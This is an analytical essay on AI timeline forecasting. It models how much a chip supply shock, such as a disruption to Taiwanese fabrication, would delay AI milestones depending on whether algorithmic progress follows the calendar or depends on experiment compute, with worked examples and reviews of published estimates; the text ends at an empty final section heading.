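# How algorithmic progress changes the AI delay caused by a chip supply shock

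## How a chip supply shock enters an AI timeline model

An AI timeline model is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Many of these models are based on compute, the computing work that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They combine projections of how much compute developers will have and how efficiently algorithms will use it. Most of the world's AI chips come from East Asia, and the most advanced ones depend on factories in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or an earthquake could cut off the supply for years. How much this would delay the forecast date depends heavily on the model's assumptions about algorithms. Algorithms might keep improving during the shortage, or their progress might slow too, because finding better ones takes experiments on the same scarce chips.

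### From chips to a date

In its simplest form the calculation has three steps. The forecaster first projects training compute (C), the compute that developers spend on training the models they put to use. The next step multiplies C by algorithmic efficiency (A), which measures how much further a unit of training compute goes than it did in a chosen base year. If better algorithms or better data let a developer match last year's capability with a quarter of last year's training compute, A has risen fourfold. Forecasters call this fall in the compute requirement software progress, or algorithmic progress. The product is effective compute (E):

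E = C × A

Finally, the forecaster picks the level of E at which the capability is expected to appear and finds the date when projected E reaches it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threshold a thousand times today's level is three years away. Because C and A multiply, doubling either one doubles E, so it is convenient to measure both in doublings and add them.

The difficult part is setting the threshold. In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec based it on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this method gave Moravec a date of 2010 and later 2040, and around 2000 it gave Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg dates in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. The report also converted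 expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute, giving a measure of effective compute, and reached a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the GATE model of the research institute Epoch AI kept that kind of threshold and added AI's contribution to its own development. Davidson's settings originally gave 2040. Since then, compute has grown and algorithms have improved faster than those settings assumed, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

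The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now bases its model on a benchmark from the evaluator METR instead of on the brain. The benchmark tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The group extrapolates this trend, guesses what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, its name for AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and works out the effective compute required. Data support only some of the model's parameters, and the group's forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They also report that in most of their simulations, most progress towards very capable AI comes from software. If that is right, changes in A during a chip shortage could matter more than changes in C.

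### What a lab does with its chips

A leading lab uses only a small part of its compute to train the models it releases. Much more goes to experiment compute (X), which is spent on trial runs that test new algorithms, data and methods. The third main use is inference, or running finished models, mostly for customers.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $5 billion that year on cloud compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion for inference. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only about $500 million of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Final training runs therefore made up roughly 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending,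 experiments and other development about two thirds, and inference a quarter.

These figures are rough. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The reports gave OpenAI's research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. The two thirds also includes work that is not quite experimentation, such as generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The figures are also in dollars, and a dollar of experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

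Still, the pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on research compute in their filings when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but final training clearly took a minority of the spending at all three companies.

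The division also shifts from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Compute for final training runs and compute for experiments can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A timeline model that tracks only the size of the largest training runs would have shown a decline that year despite the increase in R&D compute.

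### Why growth stops before the chips do

One company in Taiwan, TSMC, does nearly all of the world's leading-edge chip fabrication and packaging. If its factories stopped, new chips would stop arriving, but those already delivered would keep running, most of them in American data centres far from any fighting over Taiwan. The result would be a standstill, in which installed compute stays roughly constant. A level drop, which is a sudden loss of part of the compute already in use, would require a different sort of event.

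An energy crisis alone would probably not take many existing AI chips out of use. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written while the Strait of Hormuz was largely closed to shipping, argues that high power prices could stop planned data centres from being built but would rarely shut down finished ones. Electricity for an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs around $1,000 a year at American prices, and the chip rents for more than $15,000 a year. Power would have to become many times more expensive before it made sense for an owner to switch off hardware they had already paid for. The analysis concerned gas and helium from the Persian Gulf, but the same calculation applies to a data centre during a war over Taiwan.

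Iranian strikes in 2026 hit data centres in the Gulf states and disrupted Amazon's cloud services there. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects direct attacks on chip factories and data centres if governments come to treat AI as a national security matter during a war. Such attacks would turn a standstill into a level drop, and a model should represent the two separately.

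Assuming a standstill also overstates the shock a little, because some chips would still arrive from TSMC's factory in Arizona and from Samsung and Intel, which make advanced chips outside Taiwan. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, simulates an invasion by dividing the inflow of new chips to the leading American company by 12 to 18 and keeping its existing chips running. It also assumes that the US government gives the company its rivals' chips, so the company's compute jumps 2.5-fold at the moment of the invasion. One lab's compute could therefore grow even if the world's total did not. Developers can also move chips from one use to another, which changes how a shortage affects training.

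A standstill in chip deliveries would still be serious. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and about 1.74 million a year later, so more than three quarters of the compute it was using at the end of 2025 had arrived during that year. A standstill would affect a lab growing at this pace almost at once, long before any of its old chips wore out.

### How long the supply might be gone

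Published estimates of how long a chip supply shock would last range from under two years to about fifteen. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The author calls the second estimate "more apocalyptic", disclaims any expertise on China, and describes the post's thoughts on how a war would affect AI as mostly speculation. The author also asks for proper modelling by people who know more, and complains that AI forecasts tend to leave out such shocks without saying so.

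The two estimates are hard to compare because catching up with TSMC's technology is a different task from replacing its volume. The longer estimate, which dates from 2022, covers every kind of microprocessor and includes the time needed to rebuild tools and engineering know-how as well as factories. AI chips carry very high profit margins, so their makers could probably outbid phone and car companies for the surviving capacity. The supply of AI chips might then recover well before the overall chip supply.

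Ordinary construction times are a more reliable guide. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, and that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits. These are peacetime figures, and Epoch's researchers note that the start and end of such a lead time are hard to define, since a new factory's yields keep improving after it opens. A war could speed up permitting, but it could also remove the engineers who know how to get good yields, and that loss would be harder to make up for.

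Other evidence is mixed. *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (Semafor, 2025) reports that TSMC was speeding up its plans for advanced production outside Taiwan at the end of 2025, and every factory that opens abroad makes the potential gap smaller. But the Stimson Center, an American policy institute, considers it unlikely that US factories will replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2023) describes an exercise in which US officials and industry representatives played through a Chinese takeover of Taiwan. They found no good short-term response to the loss of chips, and most had not known how much time and money an alternative supply would take. A complete two-year stop therefore looks like a fairly optimistic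 case, or a rough stand-in for a longer period in which supply returns gradually.

### Software by the calendar, or software bought with experiments

To model such a shock, a forecaster can redraw the path of C fairly easily, but forecasters disagree about the path of A.

One assumption is that algorithms improve by some factor each year regardless of chip supply, because researchers keep having ideas. Economists would call this software progress exogenous, meaning that its rate is set outside the model. Cotra's report treated algorithms this way. Under this assumption, a standstill holds back only C, while A keeps growing.

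The rival assumption is that software progress depends on research, and that experiment compute is one of the main research inputs. Developers have to test new training methods, often at several sizes, and those tests use chips. Epoch AI similarly warns that slower growth in compute means fewer or smaller experiments, which makes new algorithms harder to find. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all include this link. They treat software progress as semi-endogenous, meaning that its rate depends on research inputs and that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so even steady progress needs growing inputs. A standstill in compute then holds back effective compute both directly, because developers cannot enlarge training runs, and through slower software progress, because they cannot add experiments.

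Intermediate positions are possible, since research also depends on people, whose supply a chip shock doesn't directly cut. In the forum simulation of an invasion, the author ran the same chip shortage under two rules, with monthly progress proportional to compute in one and to the square root of compute in the other. Under the square-root rule, a company with a quarter of the compute progresses half as fast. The author had no measurement to choose between the two rules.

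### The running example

We can compare these assumptions using one hypothetical shock. In normal times, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold (two doublings) a year, so effective compute grows sixteenfold (four doublings) a year. Then the chip supply fails and compute stays constant for two years, before resuming fourfold annual growth from the same level. Labs keep dividing their chips in the same proportions throughout, so training compute and experiment compute both follow the path in the table.

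| Years since the shock began | Compute without the shock | Compute with the shock | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4 |

The standstill permanently removes four doublings of compute. From the second year on, compute stays at one sixteenth of what it would have been, which puts hardware two years behind its original path.

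These numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Fourfold growth happens to match Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI is a single, unusually fast-growing company, and its spending on compute rose more slowly, by about 2.2 times between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Using the same rate for algorithms is also a simplification, since measured rates of software progress vary widely. The clean recovery is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because chipmakers might overbuild after a shortage and make up some of the lost production, or output from new factories might never grow at the old pace.

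## If algorithms improve on their own schedule

If algorithmic efficiency depends only on the date, a two-year standstill in chips pushes the forecast date back by less than two years. How much less depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Forecasts that run on the calendar

Cotra's biological anchors report assumed a fixed schedule in which better algorithms would halve, every two to three years, the compute needed to train a transformative AI system (one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution). Its main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

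The blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a slower rate for the forecast. Researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image benchmark, but nobody had yet built a transformative model to optimise, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly. Cotra also admitted to doing "very little research" on algorithmic trends and spending less time on them than on any other main component of the forecast.

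The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI published in 2023, turns the assumption into a formula. Leaving aside an upper limit, algorithmic efficiency in year t is

A(t) = 10^(r × (t − 2022))

where r is the number of tenfold improvements per year. Within any one run of the model, only the calendar year changes. Epoch AI started from an estimate for computer vision of 0.4 tenfold improvements a year, which is about 2.5-fold, and adjusted it using an internal poll on whether progress towards transformative models would be faster or slower. It also set a ceiling on A, because exponential gains are unlikely to continue forever. The central value for the ceiling is more than 100,000 times the 2023 level.

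Forecasters still make this kind of calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute. Extrapolating METR's task lengths by date alone would forecast no delay at all from a chip shock because, as the AI Futures Project points out, that method doesn't account for changes in compute growth.

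Treating algorithms this way did little harm for the models' original purpose. The trends available at the time looked steady. Besides the image classifiers, Cotra cited software for solving optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. A single growth rate is also easier to estimate than a full model of research. As long as research inputs grow at a constant rate, a semi-endogenous model also settles into steady software progress, so the two approaches can give the same forecast, but their forecasts diverge when something changes how fast compute grows.

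Cotra's more damaging error was underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, while later measurements suggested about 200%, or a tripling each year. The post attributes most of the gap between Cotra's forecast and newer forecasts with earlier dates to this error. The rate of algorithmic progress also has a large effect on how long a chip shock delays AI.

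### How much of the hardware delay remains

Let gC and gA be the yearly growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, both in doublings. Effective compute normally grows by gC + gA doublings a year. Suppose a shock leaves compute L doublings below its old path. Algorithms are unaffected, so effective compute is also L doublings below its old path. Once normal growth resumes, it takes L / (gC + gA) years to cover that distance, and every later threshold arrives late by that amount:

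delay = L / (gC + gA)

If the shock puts hardware τ years behind, then L = τ × gC, and the formula becomes

delay = τ × gC / (gC + gA)

In the running example, compute and algorithms each gain two doublings a year, and the standstill eliminates four doublings of compute. By the end of the second year, effective compute would have risen by eight doublings without the standstill, but it has risen by only four, all from algorithms. It then grows by four doublings a year again and reaches eight at the end of the third year. The delay is therefore 4 / (2 + 2) = 1 year, half the hardware delay.

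That delay applies to any threshold that was at least a year away when the shock began. Closer thresholds are delayed less. For example, a threshold that was six months away requires two more doublings, which take a year with algorithmic progress alone, so it arrives six months late.

The table below keeps the same chip shock and varies only the rate of software progress. Its last column shows how fast effective compute grows during the standstill, compared with normal times.

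| Software progress per year | Doublings per year | Delay (years) | Pace during the standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.38 | 1.68 | 16% |
| 2-fold | 1.00 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.12 | 44% |
| 4-fold | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6-fold | 2.58 | 0.87 | 56% |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 16-fold | 4.00 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 50-fold | 5.64 | 0.52 | 74% |

With Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold a year, algorithms offset very little of the loss, and the forecast slips by almost as much as the hardware does. The delay is about 13 months at threefold and nine months at tenfold. It changes much less than the rates do because the formula uses doublings. Going from twofold to 50-fold progress a year multiplies the annual gain by 25 but cuts the delay only from 16 months to about six.

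The last column also covers the case in which the chip supply never recovers. Effective compute would then grow at gA instead of gC + gA, which in the running example is half the normal pace, so a threshold that was five years away would take ten years to reach. Progress would slow permanently but would not stop. The exception is a model that caps algorithmic progress, as the Direct Approach does. As algorithms approach their limit, gA falls towards zero, so a temporary shock delays progress by nearly the full hardware delay, and a permanent hardware standstill eventually stops progress.

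### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers have mostly estimated gA by comparing released models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including their size, the amount of training data and their accuracy at predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data, and added a time trend that treats later models as if they were larger and had more data. The trend implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about 2.7-fold progress a year, which forecasters usually round to threefold.

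Text prediction is a narrow test, and the study left out post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives roughly sixfold progress a year.

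Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method that doesn't rely on a scaling law. It tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each of a series of capability levels. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave nearly 60-fold, but Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

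Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in 2026. Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The running example's fourfold rate is at the slow end of these central estimates, but it matches a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

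### Why the intervals are so wide

The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate, mainly because data is lacking. An estimate requires models' release dates, capabilities and training compute, but leading developers often keep the compute secret. Researchers then have to rely on outside estimates of compute, made with methods Scher calls shaky. Benchmarks also become saturated within a year or two, so few cover a long period.

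With so few models, small choices change the answer a great deal. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold progress, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and each of these slopes is based on just four models. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to drop it. Scher's results vary even more, from about twofold a year at one capability level to 30,000-fold at the level just below it. A critic in the comments took this as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two unusually inefficient models were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the objection about those two models but still considered the method unreliable.

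The 2024 study also assumed that progress depends only on the date, which implicitly treats all developers as equally good at any given time. Ho now calls that clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, once this is corrected, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the estimate. At that rate, algorithms would offset almost none of the loss in the running example, and the delay would be more than 1.8 years. The estimates may also exaggerate progress if developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, but they miss some real gains because data on post-training is thin.

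I would put less weight on Scher's figures than on the other estimates when working out the delay from a chip shock. A forecast of when AI will first pass some threshold needs the rate of progress at the frontier, whereas Scher measured how little compute developers needed to reproduce a capability that some model already had. They can do this partly through distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation does much less to raise the highest capability that a fixed stock of chips can reach.

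The rate may also have changed recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of the company's own code before post-training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This trend could reflect better algorithms, more training compute or both, so it is not enough to calculate a new value for gA, but it is a reason to be careful with rates based on older models.

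### Rates measured while compute was growing

Better data could narrow these ranges and still not show what happens when compute stops growing, because compute grew fast throughout the years the estimates cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute and METR's task lengths both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Because both trends were so steady, the data provide almost no evidence about whether one depends on the other.

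Researchers usually count as software progress whatever improvement training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. The software residual includes the effect of anything else that helped and grew alongside training compute, such as the experiment compute labs used to find better algorithms. Some of the gains may also exist only because training runs became larger. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that algorithmic improvements and larger models had arrived together and were hard to separate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for estimates of how much software progress a given amount of research produces.

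Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before the 2026 review without much growth in training compute. This doesn't establish that software advances by itself, because spending on research compute was still rising fast, at least at OpenAI, while the final training run shrank. A standstill in chip deliveries would hold back both research compute and training runs.

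## If algorithms are found by running experiments

If labs find better algorithms by running experiments, a chip standstill slows software progress as well as training, so better algorithms offset much less of the lost compute. In the running example, the delay rises from one year to nearly two. It exceeds two years only if something else also goes wrong, such as compute growing more slowly after supply returns.

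### An equation for research

Models that include this link usually borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, with experiment compute as the only research input, it reads

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and k is a constant for how productive research is overall.

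The exponent λ is the elasticity of that speed with respect to experiment compute. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles that speed. If λ is lower, extra experiments add less, perhaps because labs run overlapping tests or turn to less promising ideas. The square-root rule in the forum simulation of an invasion amounts to setting λ to 0.5.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed stock of chips raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount each year, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research on older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI, all of which suggest that β is well above zero.

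There is also some reason to think that algorithmic progress depends on compute rather than time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from the steady growth of compute budgets rather than a steady stream of discoveries.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = k × X^λ / A^β

Progress is steady when the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that experiments expand just quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty. That happens when

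gA = (λ/β) × gX

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the ratio λ/β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, as estimated by Ho and colleagues in 2024, and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This calibration is rough, since the inputs include staff as well as chips and nobody outside the labs knows how spending is divided between them. But a ratio of 1 fits the running example, where compute and algorithms both grow fourfold a year. The rest of the example sets both λ and β to 1.

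When compute growth changes, software progress does not jump to its new rate at once. It follows

dg/dt = g × (λ × gX − β × g)

The first term in the brackets is how much growing experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and the second is how much it slows as ideas get harder to find. In steady growth the two terms cancel. The equation uses continuously compounded rates, so fourfold growth a year is entered as the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

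### Two years on the same chips

During a standstill gX is zero, so only the drag remains. Starting from a growth rate g0, software progress then fades as

g = g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

In the running example, β is 1 and g0 is 1.39, which means algorithms were improving fourfold a year when the shock began. The pace dropped to about 1.8-fold a year after one year and about 1.4-fold after two.

With both exponents at 1, dA/dt is proportional to experiment compute, so with constant chips, efficiency rises by 1.39 each year, in units of its starting level. It goes from 1 to 2.39 to 3.77, whereas without the shock it would have gone from 1 to 4 to 16. Algorithms therefore gain about 1.9 doublings during the standstill instead of four.

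When chips start arriving again, experiments grow fourfold a year from their old level and software progress picks up. From year two onwards, efficiency in year t is

A(t) = 4^(t − 2) + 2.77

The first term is the efficiency that labs would have had two years earlier without any shock. The second is what they discovered while the chip stock was constant. Multiplying A by training compute, which is also two years behind, gives effective compute, which determines the date at which any threshold is reached.

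The table compares the resulting delays with those from the previous section, where algorithms improved on a fixed schedule. The last column keeps the ratio λ/β at 1 but halves both exponents.

| Threshold due without the shock (years) | Delay, fixed schedule (years) | Delay, experiments with λ = β = 1 (years) | Delay, experiments with λ = β = 0.5 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 0.94 |
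| 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

With both exponents at 1, a milestone due one year after the shock began is delayed by about 1.8 years, and more distant milestones are delayed by almost exactly two. The jump at the top of that column occurs because a threshold six months away needs two more doublings of effective compute, and algorithmic progress alone provides slightly less than that before the chips return.

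### Why the delay stops at two years

The loss of chips and the resulting loss of algorithms together delay AI by no more than the hardware delay. Less compute means fewer discoveries, so each training run achieves less. In the long run, effective compute ends up almost eight doublings behind its old path, four from the missing chips and nearly four from the missing algorithms. If algorithms kept to a schedule, it would end up only four behind. Effective compute normally gains four doublings a year, so falling almost eight behind is a delay of almost two years.

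The same limit holds for any values of λ and β, provided that β is positive and compute growth returns to normal. At worst, a two-year standstill by itself would freeze all progress, and labs would resume in year two where they were at the start. But labs can keep experimenting on the chips they have, so they resume with better algorithms and stay slightly ahead of a plain two-year postponement. That lead matters less as later discoveries outgrow those made during the standstill, so the delay approaches the hardware delay from below. Making software depend on experiments therefore removes the reduction in delay that algorithms provided, but it does not add a second delay.

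This makes the hardware delay a useful benchmark. If algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, the delay depends heavily on how fast they normally improve, but if experiments are the only input, that rate hardly matters for distant milestones. A two-year standstill then delays them by about two years, whether algorithms normally improve threefold or tenfold a year.

The forecast can slip by more than two years only if the hardware delay itself gets longer, which a drop in the level of compute would cause. If the same event destroyed half of the existing chips, compute would resume growing from one doubling lower. Regaining that doubling would take another six months of normal growth, so distant milestones would arrive 2.5 years late.

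Slower compute growth after the shock causes a much longer delay. Suppose compute only doubles each year once deliveries resume, instead of quadrupling. A threshold that was five years away then arrives about 2.3 years late if algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, but 6.5 years late if their progress depends on experiments. In the second case, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress as well, and AI falls further behind the original forecast every year.

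A slow recovery is quite plausible, because a lack of money could limit it as well as a lack of factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Two years of weak progress could leave labs with less revenue and warier investors just as they need to place large chip orders. However, scarcity might also let them charge more for the AI they already have.

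### A standstill that never ends

If the chip supply never recovers, the equation gives much stranger results. With both exponents at 1, efficiency keeps rising by 1.39 a year, and a milestone that was one year away takes almost eleven years to reach.

| Threshold due without the shock (years) | Fixed schedule (years) | Experiments, λ = β = 1 (years) | Experiments, λ = β = 0.5 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
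| 1 | 2 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 184 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | about 3,000 | 91 |

The third column is hard to take literally. It implies that the whole field, working for nearly two centuries on today's chips, could not find the algorithmic gains needed to replace two years of normal growth. This is partly because the equation leaves out everything except chips. Labs could also hire more researchers or use AI systems as researchers, and either would keep some progress going.

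The other problem is that β is hard to estimate from existing data. The two versions with experiments in the table produce identical forecasts as long as compute keeps growing at its usual rate, because only the ratio λ/β can be inferred from steady growth. The forecasts differ only when growth changes, because β alone then determines how quickly software progress fades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the return to research away from steady growth as future work. This uncertainty makes the forecast for a ten-year shock close to meaningless. It is tolerable for a two-year shock, where halving both exponents shortens the delay to a milestone one year away by only about three months.

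### Tying task length to compute

Whitfill and colleagues published the most explicit forecast based on this equation. They forecast how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time.

The paper assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms follow the Jones equation with experiment compute as the sole input. This was chosen partly for its plausibility and partly to keep the mathematics simple, and the paper acknowledges that it rules out a software-only acceleration. Adding human researchers, as an appendix does, weakens the result only slightly.

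The derivation starts from the growth of the time horizon, gH:

gH = ε × (gC + gA)

Here ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, with algorithms held constant. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, call it gR, then gA settles at (λ/β) × gR, and

gH = ε × (1 + λ/β) × gR

The time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so if λ/β was constant, ε must have been too. In that case, the time horizon is a power of effective compute, and its growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, time-horizon growth does too.

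The proportional rule skips the adjustment period. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that software progress closes half the gap to its steady rate within months when compute is growing quickly. In the running example, that takes about six months. During a standstill, however, the slowdown is increasingly gradual. The rate of software progress takes almost nine months to halve and another 17 to halve again. Taken literally, the rule implies that all progress stops on the day deliveries stop and that every milestone is delayed by exactly two years. That is close to the full equation's answer for distant milestones but somewhat too pessimistic for near ones.

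The assumption that training and experiment compute grow together is more doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues show that their formula would still hold without it if labs split compute according to its returns, and they consider both conditions plausible. But with λ/β near 1, labs would have to split compute about equally between training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used closer to 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. With that split, if compute for final training runs grew by one fewer doubling a year than compute for experiments, the formula would overstate the growth of effective compute by about 0.8 doublings a year. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for final training seems to have fallen in 2025.

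### What the model families could test

Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of their theory. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then among models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for different sets of algorithms.

They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope fitted to all 30 points explained 90.6% of the variation left after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level.

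The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, which is wasteful for the biggest ones. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error improved the fit to 94.9% and gave a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, doubling training compute with the same algorithms would lengthen the time horizon by roughly 37%.

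This slope also gives an estimate of software progress. Compute growth explains only part of the growth in time horizons. If algorithmic progress explains the rest, it is about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the running example's fourfold rate, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

The straight lines are decent evidence for the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive, since they come from only two model families and still bend a little at the top. A bigger limitation for studying a chip shock is that the test holds algorithms constant by design, so it shows how capability responds to training compute but not whether algorithms respond to experiment compute. If better algorithms arrived on a fixed schedule, the Llama and Qwen lines would look the same, yet the time horizon would keep growing after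 compute stopped growing. The researchers acknowledge that the test does not distinguish their theory from others with the same power law.

### A slowdown in OpenAI's compute

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars into operations, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that the amount of computing each dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. The projected compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

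If the old trend in time horizons continued, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. With the compute slowdown, it would reach that milestone in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after compute growth slows.

The forecast gives longer delays if the trend lines for Llama and Qwen are allowed to curve. AI then becomes able to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two, because each step in capability takes more compute than the last and labs have to take those steps during the slow period. The researchers therefore treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if the curve is real.

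These delays are long because the slowdown is permanent, as in the example where compute only doubles each year after the shock. They don't apply to a two-year interruption followed by normal growth, where the AI delay still can't exceed the hardware delay and bending the curve changes only how far away a milestone is. The researchers also published a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so readers can test a standstill themselves. The tool also assumes that chips are the only research input.

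### Progress that sped up without the chips

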